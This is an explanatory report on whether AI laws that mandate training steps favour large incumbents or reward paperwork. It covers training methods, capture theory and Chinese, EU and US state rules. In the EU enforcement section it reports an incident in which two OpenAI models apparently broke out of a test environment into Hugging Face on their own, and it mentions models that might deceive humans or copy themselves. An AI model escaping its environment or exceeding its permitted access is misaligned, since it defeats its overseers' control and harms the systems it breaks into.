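# Regulatory capture and paper compliance in AI safety rules that mandate training steps

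## Mandated training steps and regulatory capture: the basic ideas

Some proposed AI safety rules would impose mandated training steps, which are legal duties to do specific things while building a model. For example, a rule might require a company to filter certain documents out of the model's training data, or to have people rate the model's answers and then train it on the ratings. These duties govern the developer's engineering, while other rules limit what the finished model may do.

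Critics of these duties make two complaints. The first, which they usually call regulatory capture, is that the duties favour incumbents (established firms), which can afford to comply and often help to write the rules. The second is that a company can carry out the step, file the proof and release a model no safer than it would have been anyway. How far either complaint holds depends on what happens in training and how legislators word the rule.

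### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a given text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, and training means adjusting them.

Developers begin by gathering web pages, books, computer code and, increasingly, text written by other models, and then they filter this data. Some filters are lists of forbidden words. Others are small models that score each document on, for example, its usefulness to someone making a weapon, and engineers discard documents that score above a cutoff. A high cutoff leaves some dangerous material in the data, but lowering it also removes harmless text such as virology textbooks. A law could name the categories that developers must filter out, but it would also have to specify how thoroughly, because otherwise a developer could comply by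 removing one document in a million.

In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text trillions of times, and after each batch the training software adjusts the weights to make the true continuation slightly more probable. This can occupy thousands of chips for months. Legislators have so far used the amount of computation mainly to decide whom a rule covers. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of such thresholds: 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26 in a 2023 United States executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. The paper describes computation as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. The measure is crude but practical, because capabilities can appear unpredictably during training, so a duty that applies before training starts can hardly depend on what the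 model will be able to do.

A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. A law could require these examples to include refusals of certain requests.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a further kind of fine-tuning. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The standard method fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A leads by two points. The developer then adjusts the language model to raise the average of r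 − β × D, where D measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point and β sets the penalty for drifting. Nothing in the formula is specific to safety, so if the raters preferred polite answers, the model learns politeness. Developers have also begun to use other sources of feedback. Anthropic published a method in 2022 that replaces part of the human judgment with a model's, and many companies now reward models for mathematics and code that a computer can check.

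Company staff and outsiders test a model both during and after training. They measure what it can do and try to trick it into doing what it should refuse. A law can make testing compulsory, and Schuett and colleagues suggest a possible rule requiring developers to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Testing provides information about a model but doesn't change it unless someone acts on the results.

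### One requirement, written three ways

Schuett and colleagues also give an example of a mandated training step: "models must be fine-tuned using reinforcement learning from human feedback". They use it to illustrate what a specific rule looks like and do not recommend it. The rule is prescriptive, meaning that it specifies the action to take.

A legislator with the same worry could write a performance rule, which sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. Such a rule might let a developer release a model only if the model refuses at least 99% of requests for help with weapons in a test set that the regulator keeps secret. The legislator could also choose a management-based rule, under which the firm makes its own plan. A developer would then have to write down how it will keep its model from helping with weapons, follow that plan, and document that it has done so.

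These wordings require different work from an inspector. Under the specimen rule, the inspector checks the training logs to see whether the developer used human feedback. Under the performance rule, someone has to build a good test and keep it from leaking, and the inspector has to run it. Under the management-based rule, the inspector has to tell a sound plan from one that only looks sound, which is probably the hardest of these skills for a government to hire.

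They also catch different firms. A company might produce a very safe model and still break the specimen rule because it relied on a model's judgments instead of people's. Paying people to rate the model's jokes would satisfy the rule, since it doesn't specify what the raters should look for or how many ratings are enough.

Schuett and colleagues contrast specific rules with high-level principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". They compare a speed limit of 70 miles per hour with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. They list "performance-based regulation" as another name for regulation by principle, but a rule can be precise without prescribing how to meet it, as the 99-in-100 rule above is.

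They argue that specific rules give firms more certainty and make regulators' jobs easier, but go out of date quickly and encourage a "box-ticking attitude". They recommend starting with principles under close oversight, then making the requirements more specific over time as regulators build expertise. They state their assumptions, including that safety practices are immature and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which is a problem for any approach that lets developers interpret the law. Under a principle, the regulator avoids choosing a training method too early, but the firms' opportunity for influence moves from the drafting of the rule to its interpretation.

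### What counts as regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers have identified it with the idea ever since.

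Some definitions of regulatory capture are much stricter than others. *Regulatory Capture*, a survey by Dal Bó (2006), broadly defines it as "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". Dickinson (2026) quotes this definition in *Law Proofing the Future* while arguing against new laws made for particular technologies. The definition covers legislatures as well as agencies, and it doesn't require that anyone be harmed. It would count as capture if a laboratory's engineers warned a ministry that a draft rule named a filtering method that does not work, and the ministry corrected the draft. Dal Bó also gives a narrower meaning, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that should control them, but this fits an electricity supplier and its price regulator better than a field of competing AI developers.

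In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a much stricter test. They define capture as regulation being "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture therefore has to state an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

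To show that the example rule resulted from capture, a critic might first say what the public stands to gain, perhaps fewer people getting help with weapons without too much harm to competition. The critic would then show that an early draft contained a demanding performance test, that the final law required only human feedback, and that the change served the public worse. Finally, the critic would point to letters or meetings in which laboratories asked for the change, and give some reason to think legislators made it because of those requests.

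Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high bar may make them miss real cases, but they think finding capture where there is none is a far more common mistake at present. Their definition is more useful for judging a training rule. Under the broad definition, almost any technical law would count as captured, because officials who know less than the firms have to ask them for information.

Capture also comes in degrees. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture from strong. Capture is weak if a regulation's benefits, minus its costs and the loss caused by capture, still exceed the least net benefit that makes a regulation worth having. It is strong if they fall below that minimum. Suppose the minimum is zero and a rule has benefits of 10 and costs of 4. A capture loss of 3 leaves the rule worse than it should be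 but better than none, while a loss of 7 leaves the public worse off than with no rule. Proof that laboratories bent a training rule in their favor is therefore not enough to show that legislators should repeal it.

Capture can also mean less regulation. Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for cases where firms get rules weakened, or weakly enforced, against the public interest. Moss and Carpenter judge that industry now probably pushes for this much more often than it pushes to extend regulation. Either kind of capture could produce the specimen rule. Established laboratories might want it because newcomers would struggle to pay the raters, or because it describes what they already do and would help them avoid a harder test.

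*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, partly because it fears capture, but acknowledges that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep competitors out. This admission is more credible because it weakens the paper's own case. The paper also expects pressure from other groups whose livelihoods AI may threaten, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry.

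### Large firms that gain by accident, and lobbying that fails

A rule can benefit large firms even if they did not capture the regulator. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which benefited existing stations by limiting competition. Later writers commonly attributed the decision to those stations' quiet influence, but Moss and Carpenter report that a re-examination found essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

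An industry's silence about a rule, like its benefit from the rule, can be misleading evidence of capture. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the US limits on cotton dust once they had met them. He presumed that they liked how the cost of compliance made it harder for newcomers to enter. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the many obstacles to changing any American law, or public support would explain the same silence. There is also a theoretical reason for caution. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models an agency that approves products and learns about them over time, and Moss and Carpenter cite it as showing that large firms can benefit under a regulator they have not captured.

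Intent without effect is also not capture. A company that spends millions trying to shape a training rule and fails has only lobbied. Boasts and predictions don't prove capture either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, arguing that the commission could be made useful to the railroads. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss note that it records what one man with a stake in the matter expected, and is not direct evidence of what the commission did.

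Real cases tend to mix these things. Dickinson describes how California's legislature rushed through a privacy law in 2018 to head off a stricter ballot initiative. In Dickinson's account, industry lobbyists helped soften the law, and compliance costs weighed more on small firms than on large ones. The softening involved intent and action, so it was corrosive capture if it harmed the public. The heavier burden on small firms is an effect, and calling it capture would require separate evidence that somebody sought it. Dickinson adds that the ballot initiative would not necessarily have been good policy, so the harm to the public is unproved unless the public interest is defined as what voters wanted, a definition Carpenter and Moss allow.

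### The two objections

The incumbency objection is that mandated training steps favour established firms. One reason is that some compliance costs do not grow with the size of the firm. A fixed cost of $5 million is 0.5% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue, but 50% for a company with $10 million. Another is that established firms may shape the rules themselves. Dickinson argues that dominant technology companies promote standards that mirror their own internal practices, knowing that rivals with fewer resources or a different technical design will find them hard to meet. A rule that names a training method lends itself to this, since the method may be one that a dominant company already uses.

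The paper-compliance objection is that such steps produce records instead of safety. A compliance record for the specimen rule might hold contracts with raters, a count of their judgments and the logs of the training run. All of these could be genuine and the model could still explain how to make a nerve agent. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) turn this objection into a general test for AI regulation: whether compliance is feasible, and whether it has a reasonable chance of materially reducing the harm at a feasible cost. Rules designed without regard to those questions risk becoming what they call "window dressing".

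Each objection can hold without the other. Only the incumbency objection would apply to a law requiring a data filter that removes nearly everything a model could learn about nerve agents but costs every developer $5 million per model. Models would become safer, but small developers would give up. The objection would hold even without capture, for example if civil servants had written the law over the protests of every large laboratory. Only the paper-compliance objection would apply to a law requiring just a signed statement that the developer used human feedback. Signing takes a morning, so no developer would leave the market, and no model would change because the firms were all using human feedback already.

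The two objections call for different evidence and different remedies. Counts of firms entering and leaving a market can show whether a rule protects incumbents, but learning how the rule affects the models still on sale requires testing models trained with the required step against models trained without it. Exempting developers below a coverage threshold would relieve the small firm of its $5 million bill, but it would not stop a large laboratory from paying people to rate jokes.

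## What AI laws and standards require developers to do in training

China has come closest to requiring specific training steps by law. A national standard in effect since November 2025 calls on companies to filter all their training data and sets pass rates for the result. Lawmakers in the European Union and three American states have mostly left training methods to developers and instead require risk plans, tests and published documents.

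### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a binding regulation from 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people (Article 17). Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the fault through measures such as further training of the model, and report the matter. Binding Chinese law therefore already mentions retraining, but only as an example of a remedy after illegal output has been found.

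Technical documents supply the detail. The first, SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003, came from a national committee on cybersecurity standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), has a higher rank as a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The T marks it as a recommended standard, and a dealer's catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025*, classes it that way, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. The standard still matters in practice because it supports the filing system and gives officials a reference when they judge a service.

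Before collecting data from a website, supplier or open dataset, the company must check a random sample for 29 kinds of content, including incitement to subvert the state, obscenity, ethnic discrimination and invasions of privacy. If more than 5% of the sample contains any of it, the company may not collect from that source. The company must sample the data again after collection, and may not train on it if it exceeds the same limit. It must also use several sources for each language and each type of data, and combine any foreign data "reasonably" with Chinese data.

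The company must then filter all the remaining data, using keyword lists, classification models (which sort text into categories), human checks or another method. An assessor tests the filtered data. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% must be clean. The 2024 document had the same percentages but required only 4,000 items from the whole collection, so a company that trains on text, images, audio and video now needs 16,000.

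The duty to filter is prescriptive, while the pass rates are in effect a performance rule for the data. Together they address token filtering, such as removing one document in a million, because data that was still dirty would fail the sampling test. They are much less effective against material that is rare but very dangerous. Suppose one document in a million explains how to make a nerve agent. A random sample of 4,000 documents has about a 0.4% chance of including one. Software that checks a tenth of the data might find many, but the data would still be 99.9999% clean and would pass.

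The percentages suit content that is common online, such as obscenity. None of the 29 categories explicitly includes chemical or biological weapons, although one covers anything that other laws prohibit. The 2024 document told providers to watch for models that might deceive humans, copy themselves or help create such weapons, but it included no test for these risks.

The rules on fine-tuning are looser. During training, a company has to treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality. The Standardization Administration of China gives two examples of how to improve safety: optimizing the model with a bank of risky questions, and fine-tuning it on examples that annotators have labeled for safety. The assessor checks the training records for a method of this kind and for test results, so a developer could use another method. Companies that use labeled examples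 face detailed rules. Annotators need training and have to pass an exam, no one may both label and review within a task, and a reviewer has to approve every safety label.

Another clause comes closer to the specimen rule on human feedback. The 2024 document required a provider that found safety problems in a running service to optimize the model "through targeted instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning". Read literally, this made both training methods compulsory. The 2025 version adds "and other methods", which gives the developer some choice. The assessor's checklist for this clause requires monitoring logs and records of how the company handled problems, but no check that any fine-tuning took place. Neither version requires the reinforcement learning to use human feedback.

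At least 90% of the model's answers must also be free of 31 risks: the 29 that apply to data, plus inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. People judge the answers to at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and software judges the answers to at least 1,000. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate ones. The legitimate questions cover subjects such as Chinese history, religion and gender, on which a cautious developer might train a model to refuse every question.

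Because these tests average over all the risks, a model could fail completely on one risk and still pass. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on terrorism and extremism. A model that answered all 50 badly and everything else well would score 97.5% overall. The bank of 500 forbidden questions needs only 20 on that subject, and a model that answered all 20 but refused the rest would still refuse 96%. Under the 2024 document, the provider also builds the question banks, so it can know the questions in advance.

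### How filing works in China

SAC/TC260 lets a company assess itself or hire an outside agency. The company marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", attaches its evidence and submits the report when it files. The company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety assessment and the manager responsible for the legal review must all sign a self-assessment.

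A company that used a different method can explain how it achieves the same safety effect and supply proof. This makes even the duty to filter less strict, because a developer could present evidence that removing dangerous knowledge after training works as well. It would still have to mark the provision "does not conform", which lowers the overall conclusion from fully to partially met, but the document attaches no consequence to the lower result.

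By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had registered with local offices, a separate process for products that call a model already on file. These totals include 133 filings and 224 registrations added in September and October.

These figures count against a simple version of the incumbency objection, that a filing duty without a size threshold leaves only a few very large companies in the market. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because one company can file several services and nobody has counted the firms that gave up. Registration also spares a small firm from screening training data, but makes it dependent on a company whose model has passed.

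Some of those companies helped write the standard. Its drafting organizations include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as well as universities, state institutes and younger firms such as MiniMax. Their participation alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires evidence that the companies moved the text away from the public interest. It is also unclear how strictly officials apply the standard. The translators of the Standardization Administration of China's text doubt that the stricter measures are easy to enforce, because Chinese developers compete hard and release new models quickly.

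A companion standard on pre-training and fine-tuning data may contain more training duties. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published a translation of the draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. China finalized the standard in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the full final text when it published the translation.

On November 3, 2026, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The life cycle includes training, so the new standards could require specific training steps. The official named none, and China still has no national law devoted to AI.

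### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for sensitive uses of AI, which it calls high-risk, and for the general-purpose models that may underlie them. Article 10 covers high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. It requires providers to examine their training data for harmful biases, take appropriate measures against them, and identify gaps in the data. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

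The examination for bias is a mandated training step because it names something the developer must do to its data. The quality requirement is closer to a performance rule, though a vague one, since it sets no sample sizes or pass rates. Neither applies yet. An amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

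Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested their models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation has to describe how the provider curated its data, for example by cleaning or filtering. A provider that had done no safety filtering could write that down and still comply with Article 53.

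Article 53 also requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and in particular for respecting rights holders who have reserved their works from data mining. Providers must therefore keep some material out of training, but the purpose is to protect authors and publishers, so a virology paper with no such reservation can stay in.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models above the 10^25 threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, which includes trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and mitigate the risks. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Evaluation is a specific required step, but it is part of testing, not training. Article 55 leaves open how providers mitigate risks and does not mention any training method.

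The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, makes that duty more specific. Measure 5.1 requires companies that sign the code to put in place appropriate safety mitigations that hold up when people try to defeat them. The examples include filtering training data and fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests. They also include measures outside training, such as monitoring the model's inputs and outputs or releasing it in stages.

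A signatory can choose among these or use something else. Signing is voluntary, and a company that has not signed can show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Data filtering and refusal training are therefore optional under European law, much as safety fine-tuning is under the Chinese standard. In practice, however, companies may come to treat these options as requirements. A cautious legal department may recommend everything on the list because an inspector is unlikely to object to it, while a firm that uses an unlisted method has to persuade the regulator that it works.

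### EU enforcement since August 2026

Articles 53 and 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, when its AI Office gained that power. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can now request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the postponement of the high-risk rules does not affect these powers.

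Enforcement of the EU AI Act began shortly after OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had, on their own, broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare cites a recommendation from the organization Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

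The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. They were titled "Simple request for information", but the lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were not so simple. On September 11 a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

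Under Articles 53 and 55, the Commission would struggle to fine a company just for skipping a safety filter. It would have to show that the company's mitigations were inadequate as a whole, or that its documents were missing or wrong, which would be difficult for a team of 36. The Commission's power to require corrective measures might affect training more directly. If an evaluation revealed a serious risk that only retraining could remove, the Commission could in effect order a training step for that model, even if no general rule mentioned the step.

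Article 10 will depend largely on national authorities, which enforce most of the high-risk rules. By March 2026, only eight member states had reportedly notified the Commission of the contact point for market supervision that the Act requires, though the deadline was August 2025.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which legislators then amended. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in early July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois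 laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

All three laws are management-based at their core. They require large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The Illinois framework has to address risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company, according to *IL SB0315*, a summary by the bill tracker LegiScan. None of the three laws requires a developer to filter its data or fine-tune its model. A developer could do either as a mitigation, or rely on blocking dangerous requests before they reach the model.

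A training step can still become binding if the developer promises it. Suppose a company's framework commits it to filtering documents on dangerous pathogens out of the training data for every model. If the company then skips the filter, it has broken its duty to follow the framework. A rival that promises only "appropriate safeguards" takes on far less legal risk. The laws therefore give developers a reason to keep their promises vague, unless competition, reputation or the attorney general pushes them to be specific.

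When a developer releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report. In Illinois, the report covers items such as supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. All of this can go into a system card, which many companies already publish with a new model, so an established developer may have little new work to do. Illinois encourages but does not require disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

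Developers also have to report critical safety incidents. Illinois gives them 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The duty concerns what a model has done or might do, so it applies whether or not the developer filtered its training data.

Illinois goes further than the other states by requiring an annual independent audit. Wilson Sonsini reports that from January 1, 2028, a large developer must give an outside auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. The public gets a redacted version of the audit report. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

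The audit could expose one form of paper compliance, in which a company promises to filter and never does. It is less likely to help where the framework itself is weak, because the auditor checks compliance with the framework requirements. If a company never promised to filter, an auditor who thought filtering necessary would have little basis for objecting.

The penalties are small for the largest companies. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York has the same ceilings, and California's is $1 million per violation. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $1.5 billion. The revenue threshold also weakens the objection that the rules in these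 states favor incumbents, because a newcomer doesn't have to write a framework until its revenue passes $500 million, even if it trains a very large model.

### How much of the feared rule is law

None of these texts requires developers to fine-tune models with human feedback, so that rule remains only an example. China's 2024 document came closest by naming reinforcement learning as a way to fix safety problems, but the 2025 standard loosened even that provision.

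Compulsory data filtering is much closer to being law. China includes filtering in a recommended standard that supports a compulsory filing system, though the developer chooses the filter. The EU will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias from December 2027, and it already requires developers of general-purpose models to respect copyright reservations. The Code of Practice gives filtering out dangerous knowledge only as an example, and the American laws leave it to the developer's framework.

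Critics who object to mandated training steps in Europe or America are therefore mostly arguing about possible future rules. Their complaint about paperwork also applies to the rules already in force there, because those rules depend heavily on plans and reports that developers write themselves.

| Jurisdiction and text | Duty | Kind of rule | Coverage threshold | Record required | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
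| China, Interim Measures, Article 14 | Correct illegal output, for example by further training | Prescriptive, with a choice of remedy | Public generative AI services of any size | Report to the authorities | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of service, or penalties under other laws |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025, training data | Screen sources and filter all data; 96% and 98% of samples clean | Prescriptive, with a performance test | No size threshold; mainly services that could shape public opinion | Records of source checks; assessment report for filing | None of its own; works through the filing system |
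| China, GB/T 45654-2025, answers | 90% of answers clean; limits on wrong refusals and wrong answers | Performance | Same as for training data | Test results and training records | None of its own; works through the filing system |
| EU, Article 10 (from December 2027) | Examine data for bias and meet quality criteria | Prescriptive, with a loose performance standard | High-risk uses, whatever the model's size | Technical documentation | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
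| EU, Article 53 | Document training, publish a data summary, adopt a copyright policy | Prescriptive about records; management-based on copyright | General-purpose models | Technical documentation and public summary | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, Article 55, with Measure 5.1 of the voluntary code | Evaluate the model and mitigate systemic risk | Management-based, with compulsory testing | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluation results and, under the code, a safety framework and model report | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
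| California, SB 53 | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Management-based | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Framework, transparency and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Management-based | Closely matches California's | Framework, transparency and incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
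| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; undergo annual audits | Management-based, with outside verification | Closely matches California's | Framework, transparency, incident and audit reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

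## How such rules could favour large firms and reward paperwork, in theory

Hardly any law yet requires a specific training step, so predictions about who would gain from such a requirement rest mostly on economic theory. Economists developed that theory for railways, oil refiners and electricity suppliers, and some parts of it fit AI developers better than others.

### Why an industry might want regulation

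Firms may seek regulation despite its cost because it can keep out rivals. Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) lists four things a government can give an industry: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash attracts new firms that claim a share of it. Stigler used this to explain the American quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Half that sum in cash would have pleased the industry just as well, except that refiners would have had to split it with every new refinery. He hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

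An informed public would vote such favours down, but each voter loses only a little and has no reason to study the subject. The industry has a great deal at stake and can offer political parties the votes and money they need. Stigler thought it plausible that concentrated industries can invest more in lobbying, since a firm that pays for it has fewer competitors who benefit for free. Frontier developers have this advantage because there are few of them. A training step that newcomers struggled to afford would give established developers a mild form of entry control, and the public would never see the products of the start-ups that gave up.

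Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. He expected strict limits where rail journeys were short, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks or the roads were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In a second test, on when states began to license barbers, dentists and other occupations, more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and Stigler conceded that the results were not robust.

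The truck results show that the rules matched certain interests, but not that those interests wrote them. Stigler later defended inferring intent from effects, writing that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this logically incorrect in his essay for *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022) on Stigler's article. Carpenter's own model, mentioned earlier, shows that a neutral agency can reasonably approve older firms' products sooner because it has more data on those firms and is therefore less uncertain about their products. An AI regulator that had examined five models from one laboratory might clear the sixth faster than a start-up's first, even if nobody had lobbied for it.

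Stigler also described a force that works against large firms. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and they usually get more than their share of the benefits government provides. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. California's exemption for AI developers with less than $500 million in revenue follows a similar pattern, so it is consistent with Stigler's theory, which critics of AI rules often cite.

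### Why capture is usually partial

Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) turned Stigler's argument into a problem of balancing two groups. A politician sets a price p to get as much support, M, as possible. Support falls when consumers pay more and rises with the industry's profit, π. The politician therefore raises the price until the extra support from industry equals the support lost among consumers:

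M_π × π′(p) = −M_p

Here M_π is the support gained per dollar of profit, π′(p) is the extra profit from a slightly higher price, and −M_p is the support consumers withdraw. The right-hand side is positive, so profit must still be rising at the price the politician chooses. That price is therefore lower than the one a monopolist would set. At the monopoly price, a small cut would cost the industry almost nothing and still please consumers, so a politician would always make it.

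The same reasoning applies if the politician is choosing how hard to make it for new AI developers to enter the market. Shutting them out completely would lose the politician support among start-ups, their investors and their customers. Under the model, we would expect a compromise, such as a costly training step with an exemption for small developers. The model's flexibility is also a weakness, because almost any rule looks like a compromise between some set of interests.

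Peltzman now thinks that capture theory is better at explaining how agencies behave than why legislators create them. In an essay in Lancieri and colleagues' collection, he points out that industries fought the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s. After losing, they usually gained influence over how the agencies worked. Carpenter similarly notes that the drug companies that stood to gain most from the American laws of 1938 and 1962 fought both hard.

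A laboratory's opposition to a training bill is therefore poor evidence about whether the bill would help that laboratory against rivals. The theory also suggests looking for capture later, for instance when an agency issues guidance on which data filters are good enough.

Peltzman saw how much an industry's power can change. In 1971 he worked on a White House plan to deregulate road and rail freight. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the planners to drop it because the truckers and their union had frightened so many members. Four years later, as president, Ford made the same reform a priority. Inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the government was paying billions to cover railway losses. Within five years Congress had passed everything in the 1971 plan.

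Bad rules may also arise without industry influence. In another essay from the collection, the economist Andrei Shleifer blames many bad policies on ideology, ignorance and agencies with too narrow a task. His example is the European Union's purchase of COVID-19 vaccines, where he thinks officials concentrated on a low price and neglected the harm from delay. Officials could similarly require a useless training step, perhaps because they knew of no other.

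### What the regulator doesn't know

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole trace capture mainly to unequal information. In their model, a firm knows its own costs, an agency sometimes discovers them, and a legislature relies on the agency's reports. The agency can hide evidence but cannot forge it.

Suppose the government reimburses a firm for a job that the firm says costs $30 million, and the agency finds proof that it costs $10 million. The agency's silence is then worth $20 million to the firm. Because bribes are illegal and promises of future jobs are unreliable, suppose also that each dollar of benefit to the officials costs the firm two dollars to deliver. The firm can then offer them at most $10 million in benefits. The legislature can keep the agency honest by rewarding it with at least that much for reporting the proof. It can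 also change the contract so that the firm gains less from the agency's silence. Laffont and Tirole show that the threat of capture makes this second response worthwhile, even though it weakens the firm's incentive to cut costs.

Governments seldom reimburse AI developers for safety work, so a developer might instead benefit if the agency accepts a cheap filter as adequate, when the developer knows from its own tests that dangerous material gets through. The model implies that industries are most powerful when they benefit from the legislature's ignorance, because officials can help them just by keeping quiet.

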